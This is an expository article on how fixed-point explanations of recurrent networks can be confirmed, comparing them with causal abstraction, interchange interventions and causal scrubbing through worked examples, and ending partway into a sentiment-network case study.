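# When is a fixed-point explanation of a recurrent network confirmed? Dynamical evidence and the causal-abstraction standard

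## What does a fixed-point explanation of a recurrent network claim?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of activity, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Neuroscientists train such networks on laboratory tasks to get hypotheses about brain circuits. Training a network to perform a task doesn't reveal how it does so, and plotting the activity of single units over time rarely helps. A common approach is to find the network's fixed points, the hidden states at which its activity stops changing, and describe the computation as movement towards, away from and between them. In such an explanation, the network remembers an item by settling into a fixed point and keeps a running total as a position along a line of fixed points.

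Fixed-point explanations are easier to propose than to confirm, because a network can have fixed points that play no part in its task. Researchers who study transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have developed causal tests for their explanations. The main ones, interchange interventions and causal scrubbing, replace parts of a network's activity and check the effect. Whether a fixed-point explanation could pass such tests depends on its exact claims.

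### The update and its fixed points

In discrete time the network comes down to one rule:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here h(t) is the hidden state at step t, x(t) is the input at that step, and F is the function learned in training. A separate readout, often a weighted sum, turns the state into an output. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural computation, write discrete-time recurrent models in this general form, which covers both plain recurrent networks and gated ones (LSTMs and GRUs) that learn what to keep in memory.

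Now hold the input constant at some value x. A fixed point is a state h* that the update returns unchanged, so that F(h*, x) = h*. The smallest useful example is a network with a single unit and an input u:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t))

The function tanh is S-shaped and maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With u = 0, a fixed point satisfies h = tanh(2h), which has three solutions: 0, about +0.96 and about −0.96. If the unit starts at 0.1, it moves through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 and settles at 0.96. Starting at −0.1 gives the same values with negative signs. The unit stays at 0 only if it starts at exactly 0. So the unit stores one bit, the sign of its resting state, and keeps it after the input returns to 0.

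To overwrite the bit, an input has to carry the state across 0. From −0.96, a one-step pulse does this if it is larger than about 1.92, since 2 × (−0.96) + 1.92 = 0. A pulse of 1 moves the state only to −0.72, and it then returns to −0.96.

The fixed points depend on the input as well as the weights. Under a weak constant input u, the unit still has three fixed points, slightly displaced. Once u exceeds about 0.53, the lower stable point and the unstable one merge and disappear, and every starting state ends up near +1. Analysts therefore have to choose an input before they search for fixed points. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, kept inputs that specify a task condition at their actual value and set inputs that vary over time to zero. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection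 Problem* (2026), which studies networks that classify what a user wants, splits the analysis into three steps: find the fixed points under constant input, study the linearized dynamics around them, and then work out how changing inputs alter those dynamics.

### The search

The standard method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, which the journal Neural Computation printed in 2013. They worked in continuous time, where F gives the velocity of the state, and minimised half the squared speed. They remarked that discrete-time networks present no extra difficulty. For those, the quantity to minimise is, up to a constant factor,

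q(h) = ||h − F(h, x)||²

which is the squared distance that one update moves the state while x stays constant. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. An optimiser starts from some hidden state and adjusts that state (the weights stay as they are) until q is as small as it will go.

Running the network would find stable fixed points but miss saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. The tanh unit shows how running a network differs from minimizing q, although its unstable point at 0 only repels. For this unit, q(h) = (h − tanh 2h)². A downhill search on q from 0.1 ends at 0, whereas the unit itself would move from 0.1 toward 0.96. Only searches that start above about 0.44, where q has a local maximum, lead to 0.96.

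In a large network q has many local minima, so analysts repeat the search from many starting states, usually drawn from the network's activity during its task. Sussillo and Barak did this with a 1000-unit network trained as a "3-bit flip-flop", which receives pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and has to keep reporting the sign of the last pulse on each. From 600 starting states they obtained 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits, and sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. When they raised the height of one input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle and then crossed to the next memory, much as the tanh unit crosses 0. The remaining two points had four unstable directions each, and the trajectories leaving them joined three memory states "with no obvious utility".

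A search can also stop at a point where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak kept these slow points because, they argued, few real tasks require infinite memory or precision. For example, if the tanh unit receives a constant input of 0.55, just past the value at which two of its fixed points vanish, its state moves by less than 0.01 per step near −0.71. A unit that starts at −0.96 takes about 25 steps to get above 0, which is slow enough to serve as a memory in a task that lasts five steps. In a network they trained to average the last two input pulses, Sussillo and Barak found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points and only two true fixed points. They had to simulate the network for 1000 seconds to see the drift along the sheet, while an ordinary trial took about 30 seconds.

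Researchers must choose how slow a state has to be to count as approximately fixed. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, divided q by the number of units, accepted any state with a value below 10⁻⁸, and reported similar results with other thresholds. The 10⁻⁸ threshold allows a typical unit to move by 0.0001 per step, which is negligible over ten steps but could add up to 0.1 over a thousand if the drift kept its direction. Repeated searches also cannot prove that the list of fixed points is complete.

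### Linearization and kinds of attractor

Close to a fixed point the update is nearly linear, and this is what makes fixed points useful for explanation. To first order, a small deviation from h* evolves as

h(t+1) − h* ≈ J_rec (h(t) − h*) + J_inp (x(t) − x*)

where x* is the constant input from the search. J_rec, the recurrent Jacobian, is a table of derivatives: how much the next value of each unit changes per small change in the present value of each other unit. J_inp does the same for the inputs. The eigenvectors of J_rec are directions along which a deviation keeps its direction and only changes size, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so at every step. A deviation shrinks if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state rotate.

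In the tanh unit the Jacobian is one number, the slope of the update. At 0 the slope is 2, so small deviations double with every step. At ±0.96 it is about 0.17, so five sixths of any small disturbance is gone after one step. The slope is also the eigenvalue λ, which is easier to interpret as a time constant, τ = |1/ln|λ||. Maheswaranathan and colleagues obtain this formula by setting λᵗ equal to e^(−t/τ). An eigenvalue of 0.17 gives a memory of about half a step, an eigenvalue of 0.99 about 100 steps, and one of 0.999 about 1000.

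These eigenvalues distinguish the structures that fixed-point explanations rely on. If every eigenvalue has |λ| below 1, the fixed point is a point attractor, and all nearby states return to it. Point attractors store discrete items, like the bit in the tanh unit or the eight memories in the flip-flop. A line attractor is a curve of fixed or slow points. Deviations away from the curve die out, but λ is very close to 1 along it, so the state stays where an input has pushed it and its position can store a continuous quantity. The simplest line attractor is the rule h(t+1) = h(t) + u(t), which adds up its inputs and has a fixed point at every value of h. If the rule is instead h(t+1) = 0.99h(t) + u(t), the only fixed point is at 0, but over twenty steps the rule still adds up its inputs with a slight leak.

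The basin of an attractor is the set of states from which the network settles to it. For the tanh unit with u = 0, the basins are the positive and the negative numbers, and the unstable point at 0 is the border between them. With more units, the border can be a surface made up of all the states that flow into a saddle. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) computes such a surface, which separates the basins of two point attractors in a network trained on a two-choice decision task.

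Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which gives mathematical support for explaining a nonlinear network through its linearizations. Under the theorem, a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearization in some neighbourhood of a hyperbolic fixed point, which is one with no eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1. An exact line attractor fails that condition because its eigenvalue along the line is 1. Smith and colleagues mention non-hyperbolic points as a potential theoretical issue but add that it has not seemed to matter much in practice.

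The theorem also gives no size for the neighbourhood. With the tanh unit at 0.5, roughly halfway between two fixed points, the true next state is 0.76. Linearizing around +0.96 gives 0.88, and linearizing around 0 gives 1.0. Neither approximation is accurate, and the analyst has to choose between them. Eigenvalues can also be a poor guide to short-term behaviour. For a recurrent image classifier called a Continuous Thought Machine, *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) reports fixed points where the Jacobian's eigenvalues are all below 1 in magnitude but some deviations can still grow for a step before they decay.

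### Four claims in one

The method rests on the hypothesis, stated by Smith and colleagues, that trained networks solve their tasks by mechanisms that the linearized dynamics around fixed and slow points describe well. Someone who offers a fixed-point explanation of a particular network may be making as many as four claims, and some of them can be true while others are false.

The existence claim is that the network has particular fixed points, with particular eigenvalues, under a given input. A successful search for fixed points establishes only this claim. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* finds that an untrained Continuous Thought Machine also has attracting fixed points, with a median largest eigenvalue of 0.05, so attraction in that model comes from the architecture and is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The trained flip-flop network has two fixed points that appear idle, which suggests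 that a fixed point in a trained network need not be part of a learned mechanism either.

The proximity claim is that the hidden state comes near the structure while the network does its task. The structure can exist without this being true. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues, 2022) analyses large networks with random weights strong enough to make the activity chaotic. The number of fixed points grows exponentially with the number of units, but they lie in a thin shell around the origin, and the activity lies in a second shell outside it. In the limit of infinitely many units, the two shells do not overlap. Still, the activity passes the fixed points at a fairly small angle, and the velocity predicted by linearizing at the nearest fixed point correlates at about 0.5 with the true velocity. Stubenrauch and colleagues call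 the fixed points partially attracting landmarks, which seems fair given that correlation.

The next claim is descriptive. It holds that the dynamics around the fixed points describe how the state moves, which can be true even when the state is far from those points. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies a constant input specified. For each frequency they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state traces, far from the state itself. They conceded that fixed points need not influence such distant activity, but the rotation rate in the linearization at each point agreed closely with the target frequency. The linear approximation also held out to the loops themselves, since the linear term of the expansion was at least twice as large as the quadratic term along all 51.

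The last claim, dependence, is that the network's behaviour relies on the structure. Suppose two tanh units sit side by side and receive the same pulses, but the readout uses only the second. The earlier claims all hold for the first unit. It has two attractors, its state sits at one of them between pulses, and the slope of 0.17 describes how it settles. Its state also predicts the output perfectly, but removing the unit would leave the output unchanged. Such units are much harder to spot in a network of a thousand, and a plot of fixed points does not reveal them.

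### Four criteria

Searching for fixed points settles the claim that they exist, and measuring how far visited states are from them settles the claim of proximity. The claims of description and dependence need other evidence, for which there are four criteria.

The structure is necessary if removing it, while leaving the rest of the network intact, makes the behaviour fail. In the tanh unit, lowering the weight from 2 to 0.5 leaves 0 as the only fixed point and erases the bit.

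The structure is sufficient if it produces the behaviour without the rest of the network. For example, a two-position switch that flips at the right pulse height could replace the tanh unit. Sufficiency bears on description, since it shows that the structure includes enough to produce the behaviour. It does not establish that the original network depends on the structure, because that network may produce the same behaviour by other means.

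An explanation meets the held-out prediction criterion if it correctly forecasts the network's states or outputs on inputs not used to construct it. This criterion tests only whether the explanation describes the network accurately over the range of inputs tested. An explanation based on the bystander unit would meet it.

An explanation is faithful under intervention if the network responds as the explanation implies when someone changes its state or weights. If the tanh unit is moved from +0.96 to +0.3, it should return to +0.96. If it is moved to −0.3, it should settle at −0.96, and the output should change with it. This criterion tests the explanation's description of the network in states that the task may never produce. When the prediction includes the output, the criterion also tests dependence. For example, flipping the bystander unit by hand does not change the readout.

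## What do interchange interventions and causal scrubbing require of an explanation?

Faithfulness under intervention is easy to check in the tanh unit because the explanation implies that moving the state to −0.3 should flip the output. Explanations of transformers usually start out vaguer. For example, the hypothesis that a model adds two numbers before it adds the third doesn't specify which activations to change or what should happen afterwards. Researchers therefore write the explanation as a small program, change something in the program, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the two still agree.

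### Two causal models and a map between them

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from those of the others. A hard intervention replaces some of the mechanisms with constants and leaves the rest unchanged.

A neural network already fits this definition. Its activations are the variables and its weights supply the mechanisms, and researchers can read and set every variable exactly, which they can't do with a brain or an economy. But a causal model with millions of variables doesn't help anyone understand the network, so the explanation is a second, high-level model with only a few variables.

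*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that receives three digits a, b and c and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, S = a + b and w = c, and outputs S + w.

An alignment map, written τ, assigns a part of the network to each variable in the high-level model and gives a rule for translating that part's activity into the variable's value. For example, if a unit L₁ has activity 0.1 × (a + b), τ assigns L₁ to S and multiplies its activity by ten to get a + b. τ leaves out parts of the network that have no counterpart in the high-level model.

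The high-level model H is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every input and every intervention i on the aligned parts,

τ(N under i) = H under τ(i)

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the high-level model. For example, suppose the input is (1,2,3) and the researcher sets L₁ to 0.9. If the network uses L₁ as proposed, its output becomes 12, and τ gives S = 9 and output 12. On the right, 0.9 translates to S = 9, and the high-level model computes 9 + 3 = 12. If L₁ merely tracked a + b without feeding the output, the network would still output 6 and the condition would fail.

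The condition allows the network to be much messier than its explanation. L₁ may have incoming connections from c, and its activity may even correlate with c, as long as this doesn't change L₁'s downstream effects.

### Swapping activity between two inputs

Writing out τ for a real network is laborious, since it requires knowing how the activity encodes each value. An interchange intervention gets around this by letting the network supply its own code. For the adder, with base (1,2,3) and source (4,5,6), it goes like this:

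1. Run the network on the source and record the activity at L₁.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite L₁ with the recorded activity.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and read the output.
4. Do the same in the high-level model: set S to its source value, 4 + 5 = 9, and keep w at its base value, 3.

The high-level model predicts 9 + 3 = 12, which is a demanding prediction because 12 is not the right answer to either input. An output of 6 would mean that L₁ has no influence, and an output of 15 would suggest that L₁ carries the sum of all three digits. An output of 9 would be ambiguous, because L₁ might carry only a (4 + 2 + 3) or only b (1 + 5 + 3). A source of (4,7,6) would distinguish these two cases, since the output would be 9 if L₁ carries only a, 11 if it carries only b, and 14 if it carries S.

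Probing, an older method, trains a classifier to predict a value from the network's activity. A probe would read the stored bit perfectly from a tanh unit that the readout ignores. Geiger, Lu and colleagues show the same problem with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

Geiger and colleagues show that the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the adder if the outputs agree for every pair of base and source and the corresponding test for w also succeeds. Three digits give 1000 inputs, and so a million pairs for S, which a computer can check one by one. There are too many English sentences to check every pair, so researchers sample pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction.

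IIA needs a baseline because the explanation predicts no change in the output for some swaps. In the adder, two random pairs of digits have the same sum 6.7 percent of the time, so an accurate network scores 6.7 percent even at a location that has no effect on the output. If S were a single bit, with both values equally common and the output always depending on it, such a location would score 50 percent.

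Geiger and colleagues' main experiment used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Their sentences combine quantifiers and negation, as in "every baker eats no bread". A classifier built on BERT, an early transformer language model, got 88.5 percent of the test pairs right. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, got 46.3 percent, despite scoring 99.4 percent on its training data. The high-level models were simplified versions of the logical procedure that had generated the labels, with variables such as the relation between the two object phrases. The BERT classifier partly implemented this causal structure and the LSTM didn't. The contrast is less informative because the LSTM failed the task, so it could hardly have been following the procedure that solves it.

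### Learning where a variable is

An interchange intervention tests one proposed location for a variable, but the variable may be spread across several units. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers can miss real structure if they test the wrong alignments.

Suppose the adder has two hidden units, h₁ = a + b + c and h₂ = a + b − c, and reads its answer from h₁. Neither unit holds S. Swapping h₁ from the source gives 15, and swapping h₂ changes nothing. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

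r₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = √2 (a + b)

r₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = √2 c

The first new axis encodes S and the second encodes c. If we take r₁ from the source (9√2), keep r₂ from the base (3√2), and rotate back to the original axes, we get h₁ = 12 and h₂ = 6, and the network outputs 12.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. It freezes the network's weights and trains only an orthogonal matrix, which turns the activity space without stretching it. The researcher chooses how many of the new axes represent the variable. For each pair of inputs, the procedure rotates both states, swaps their values along those axes, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the outputs closer to the ones the high-level model predicts. The researcher measures IIA on new pairs to check whether the rotation generalizes. Geiger and colleagues extend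 their theory to variables that share the same units by treating this procedure as an ordinary intervention in translated coordinates.

### How much work the map may do

A learned map can do some of the computing itself. An early layer of the adder might contain only a copy of the three digits, with no addition done yet. We can rotate a and b so that one axis is (a + b)/√2 and the other is (a − b)/√2, then replace the first coordinate of (1,2,3) with that of (4,5,6). Rotating back gives the digits (4,5,3), and the network answers 12. The layer passes the test for S although it has not computed S. The result does establish that later layers respond to a and b only through their sum.

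For this to work with a rotation, the variable has to be a linear function of the activity. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, though. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any function, then under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activity, like a lookup table, and work out the value of any high-level variable. Another is that the activity in each layer can still lead to every possible output, so whatever output the high-level model predicts, the map can insert a state that produces it.

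They also tried it in practice, on language models with random weights. The task was indirect object identification: after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", the next word should be "Mary". An untrained model can't do this, yet the non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 percent.

Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks encode variables linearly, and may miss variables encoded in another way, but without the restriction a successful search is no longer evidence for the explanation. Researchers haven't agreed on a compromise. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) figure therefore means little without a description of the maps that the search allowed, and a sensible control is to run the same search on an untrained network. Fixed-point explanations face this problem because position along a curved line attractor is a non-linear function of the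 hidden state.

### Scrubbing away what shouldn't matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead tests for changes that should have no effect. If an explanation is right, many changes to the network's activity should not affect its behaviour, and the method makes as many of those changes as it can at once.

A hypothesis has three components. The first is the network written as a graph of computations, split up as finely as the researcher likes. The second is a smaller graph, the interpretation. The third is a correspondence that assigns each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. Under the hypothesis, network nodes with no interpretation node assigned to them are unimportant.

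For the adder, take (1,2,3) as the reference input, with the correct answer 6. The algorithm works backwards from the output. Under the hypothesis, only a + b matters at L₁, so the algorithm picks a random input with the same sum for L₁, say (0,3,7). It takes the third digit from a random input with c = 3, say (8,4,3). It then treats L₁ the same way, taking the first digit from any input with a = 0 and the second from any input with b = 3. If L₁ also has a connection from c, the value for that connection comes from an input picked with no constraint. The network then runs on these substituted values, and if the hypothesis is right, it still outputs 6.

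Redwood Research replaces unimportant activity with activity from other inputs because the more common methods, setting it to zero or its average, can push the network outside its normal range. The replacement activity keeps its usual distribution and loses only its connection to the current input.

The score compares three average losses, where loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are:

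share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model) × 100%

L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is the loss after all the replacements, and L_random is the loss of a no-information baseline. The result can be negative or exceed 100 percent, so it is only loosely a "share".

### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The explanation consisted of three claims. First, three attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, and the other checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. Second, the equality check depends on an earlier head that computes the proportion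 of opening parentheses. Third, the depth check draws on every position in the string.

The scrubbed network recovered 88 percent of the loss with the first and second parts, 84 percent with the first and third, and 72 percent with all three. The decline is natural because a more detailed explanation allows more replacements. The full version combined activity from up to 51 different inputs in one run.

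The baseline makes these percentages look better than they are. It is the loss with shuffled labels, which is 4.30, while the intact network has a loss of 0.0003. Only 26 percent of the test strings are balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 percent would have a loss of 0.573. By the same formula, that program recovers about 87 percent. The full explanation, at 72 percent, has a loss of about 1.2, so the scrubbed network does worse than a constant guess. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the scrubbed network stays as confident as the original and log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, which the constant guess never makes. Even so, it is hard to interpret the score as meaning that the explanation is 72 percent complete.

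### Induction heads

The other test case was induction, a behavior of language models for which earlier work had given a simple explanation. If "Abernathy" has occurred in a text and "Aber" later appears, the model predicts "nathy". An attention head forms a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and copies a value from wherever they match. In that explanation, the key holds the preceding token (a word or piece of a word), which a first-layer head has copied there. The query and the value come directly from the tokens at their own positions.

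The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports results for a language model with two layers of eight heads each. On text where induction tends to help, the model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different, randomly chosen text. The explanations had to recover this gap of 0.053. The initial, neat explanation recovered 35 percent of it and was then revised four times.

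| Hypothesis about what the induction heads use | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token and preceding token, as in the neat account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the usual output of all first-layer heads for those tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
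| Last three tokens, with three heads simplified for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The explanation in the last row scores lower than the one above it, but the researchers preferred it because it makes a more specific claim. It treats three first-layer heads as if they attended only to the current token, although they mostly attend to copies of that token.

The table also shows why it matters to scrub everything together. Each part of the neat account recovered at least 51 percent when tested separately, so someone who had stopped there would have thought the account roughly right. Even 86 percent recovery confirms only which paths carry the relevant information, not what the information means, because every node in these interpretations simply passes its input on. The percentages also can't be compared with those for the parenthesis checker, where the baseline was shuffled labels.

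### Changed outputs and preserved outputs

Under the same hypothesis about the adder, the answer should change from 6 to 12 in an interchange intervention but stay at 6 in causal scrubbing. This difference affects which mistakes each method can catch. Causal scrubbing permits swaps only between inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, so a hypothesis under which every detail of every activation matters permits no swaps and passes perfectly. A hypothesis can't avoid an interchange test this way, because the high-level model must specify an output for every swap. However, causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements in one run, so it catches errors that appear only in combination.

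In the earlier pair of tanh units, both store the bit, but the readout uses only the second. Suppose someone claims that the first unit alone holds the bit. This explanation fails an interchange intervention on the first unit, because the output doesn't change as predicted. It also fails causal scrubbing. Since the explanation treats the second unit as unimportant, scrubbing replaces that unit's activity with activity from random inputs, which ruins the output.

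Suppose the claim is that the two units hold the bit jointly. Swapping both units' values changes the output as predicted. Causal scrubbing replaces each unit's value only with values from runs that ended on the same bit, so the output stays the same. The explanation therefore passes both tests, even though only one of the units affects the output. Neither test requires the smallest sufficient set of parts, so an explanation can pass even if it includes an attractor that the network never uses.

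### Known failures and the replies to them

Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so errors can cancel. If a network has a loss of 1 on half its inputs and 3 on the other half, and scrubbing reverses the two, the average is 2 both times and the hypothesis scores 100 percent. Redwood Research describes a subtler case, in which a network can have both a heuristic and components that suppress it. On inputs where the heuristic works, those components only increase the loss, so an explanation that omits them scores too high.

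The parenthesis checker showed a similar problem. One account of the depth check recovered 77 percent of the loss, while a more specific version, which should have done no better, recovered 84 percent because drawing the parts of a signal from separate inputs weakened some misleading activity. The proposed remedies are to compare losses input by input and to let an adversary choose the most damaging replacements that the hypothesis allows. However, comparing losses input by input requires the explanation to account for random noise in the network, which may be of no interest.

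Neither test can distinguish procedures inside a single node if they are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. For example, if an explanation treats a whole block of the network as one node that sorts a list, neither test can show which sorting algorithm the block uses. Splitting the node into its steps makes the difference testable. The tests also establish agreement only on the inputs in the test set, and two mechanisms that agree on all of them may give different outputs on other inputs.

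Dependence on the test inputs causes other problems. If two features always occur together in the data, the tests can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other, and strongly correlated features are nearly as hard to distinguish. For the parenthesis checker, a version of the explanation in which two heads checked only for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses recovered 88 percent. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised this to 93 percent, but the 88 percent score had given no indication that a feature was missing. The researchers also tested only random strings, leaving out the adversarial ones that the network found difficult.

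Causal scrubbing is also difficult to apply to line attractors because its original form swaps activity only between inputs with exactly the same value of a feature. Position along a line is continuous, so the data may contain no two such inputs. Redwood Research worked on a generalised version that gives different swaps different probabilities, which allows swaps between inputs with nearly equal values, but reported unsolved conceptual problems with it.

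### Sampling error and selection

An IIA figure is also an estimate from a sample. If 90 of 100 randomly drawn interventions succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83 to 94 percent. If 300 of 300 succeed, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 would fail. That bound applies only to pairs drawn the same way, and it assumes the draws are independent. Twenty inputs yield 380 ordered pairs of different inputs, but one unusual input affects 38 of them, so testing all 380 provides much less information than testing 380 independently drawn pairs.

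Searching for the best location biases its score upwards. Suppose a researcher tests 100 idle locations on 100 pairs each, where chance is 50 percent. If the scores vary independently, the best location will reach about 62 percent by luck. Choosing the location on one set of pairs and scoring it on another removes this bias. It doesn't solve the problem of overpowered maps, because a map can generalise to new pairs and still itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Certainty requires checking every case, as with the adder's million pairs, or proving a bound that covers the untested cases.

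### How far transformer explanations pass

Explanations of toy networks have done fairly well under causal scrubbing. In the discussion of Redwood Research's post, one researcher reported that an explanation of small networks that do modular arithmetic held up. The record is weaker for language models. Variengien tested the best-known circuit for indirect object identification, which he had helped to describe. His first experiment scrubbed only attention heads and not the MLP layers, the network's other main components, because the original paper hadn't studied them. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later called the results on this task mediocre.

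Shlegeris went further and wrote that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. He credited causal scrubbing with convincing his team to give up interpretability research. He thought few others adopted the method partly because it's a nuisance to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad, "IMO because they actually are unimpressive". Others have objected that the bar may be too high, a worry that Neel Nanda, who studies transformer circuits, raised when the post appeared.

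There is no agreed score at which an explanation passes. A few months after publication, one author admitted confusion about what the percentages meant, and said that scores around 95 percent would have made it natural to call an explanation basically correct. The same author proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail.

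## How did one line-attractor explanation fare against the four criteria?

In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave a fixed-point explanation of recurrent networks trained for sentiment classification. Such a network reads a review word by word and then labels it positive or negative. According to the explanation, the network keeps a running total of the positive and negative words it has read as a position along a line attractor. A follow-up study in 2020 showed that this explanation had left out part of the mechanism. Together, the two studies tested prediction, sufficiency and necessity, but they tested necessity only for the part found in 2020, not for the line attractor.

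### Four predictions

The 2019 study covered LSTMs, GRUs, update gate networks (a simpler gated design) and vanilla recurrent networks. The researchers trained each architecture separately on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, then analysed the best network from each of the twelve combinations. The sign of the readout's output, called the logit, decides the label.

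Their running example was the LSTM trained on Yelp. They collected its hidden states over 1000 test reviews and used principal components analysis to find the directions along which the states varied most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90 percent of the variance, while the variance in an untrained network was spread over many more. The state started near the middle of the plane formed by the top two directions and moved in small steps toward one end for positive reviews and the other end for negative ones. "Amazing" and "horrible" pushed it in opposite directions, and neutral words barely moved it.

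The network's dynamics looked like a line attractor, and the researchers worked out four things that should be true if they were. The first was that the fixed points should lie along a single curve that runs in the direction the readout measures. A search with the input set to zero found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture, and they lay along such a curve. A second method, which fits a curve in the full state space rather than in a flat projection, ordered the points in nearly the same way. The researchers also started the network from random states it had visited during test reviews and let it run without input. It almost stopped moving within a few steps, and often it was barely moving at the start, so the claim that its states stay near the fixed points also holds.

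Under the hypothesis, every fixed point must also attract nearby states while leaving their position along the line almost unchanged. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1000 words, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the remaining modes had shorter ones. After about 175 words, the length of an average Yelp review, a mode with a time constant of 1000 words retains 84 percent of the first word's contribution, compared with 17 percent for a mode with a time constant of 100.

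The other two predictions concern the words. Positive and negative words should push the state in opposite directions, and the network should add up these pushes along the line. For the slow mode, the linearization gives the effect on the final state of a word x that comes k steps before the end:

effect ≈ λᵏ (ℓ · J_inp x) r

Here J_inp x is the immediate push from the word. The vector ℓ, a left eigenvector of J_rec, determines how much of that push enters the slow mode, and the state then moves along r, the matching right eigenvector. Because λ is close to 1, the effect hardly depends on when the word occurred. The researchers computed ℓ · J_inp x for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, which they had sorted with a separate word-count classifier. Positive and negative words gave large values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The vector r also ran along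 the line of fixed points, unlike randomly drawn directions.

All four predictions held for the Yelp LSTM, and the other networks gave similar results. The clearest exception was the vanilla network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

This is good evidence for existence, proximity and description. It also partly supports dependence. The line runs in the direction of the readout, so any movement along it must change the output at that moment, whereas the readout ignored the bystander unit. But nobody had yet moved the state along the line to see whether the change lasted to the end of a review.

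### Accurate steps and inaccurate reviews

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested how well the linearization predicts the LSTM's next state. They took the true state before each word and applied the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point. Across many test reviews, the prediction error was around 10 percent of the length of the state vector.

This comparison is a lenient test of accuracy. If a typical word moves the state only slightly, predicting no movement would also give a small error by this measure, and the study doesn't report that error. The test also restarts from the true state at every word, so an error at one word can't affect the prediction at the next.

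Without these corrections, the linearized system drifted away from the network. Its classification accuracy was "much worse" than the LSTM's, though the study gives no number. A tiny error in an eigenvalue can cause this. If the network's slow eigenvalue is 0.999 and the approximation's is 0.99, their predictions for a single step differ by less than 1 percent. But their time constants are about 1000 and 100 words, so by the end of an average review the approximation has lost most of what the network retains.

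The researchers also trained a linear recurrent model from scratch on the same task, and it was only about 3 percent worse than the LSTM. They concluded that the linearized network failed because its approximation errors accumulated, not because linear dynamics are too weak for the task.

Linear integration is sufficient to classify most reviews, since the trained linear model does it. But that model has its own weights, so its success is no evidence of how the LSTM works. For the explanation to be sufficient, the linearization derived from the LSTM itself should reproduce the LSTM's behaviour, and it didn't. The line attractor explanation could still be right, because the researchers ruled out only a *single* linearization as a replacement, and a curved line may need a different one at each position. Later researchers trained networks to stay close to their linearizations, which reduces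 this problem but changes the network under study.

Accuracy on this task is also weak evidence about mechanism. A bag-of-words classifier adds up a fixed weight for each word, ignoring word order. In the 2019 study it scored 93.37 percent on Yelp, against 95.05 for the LSTM and 95.84 for the GRU. On IMDB it scored 88.53 percent and beat all four recurrent networks.

### What the running total left out

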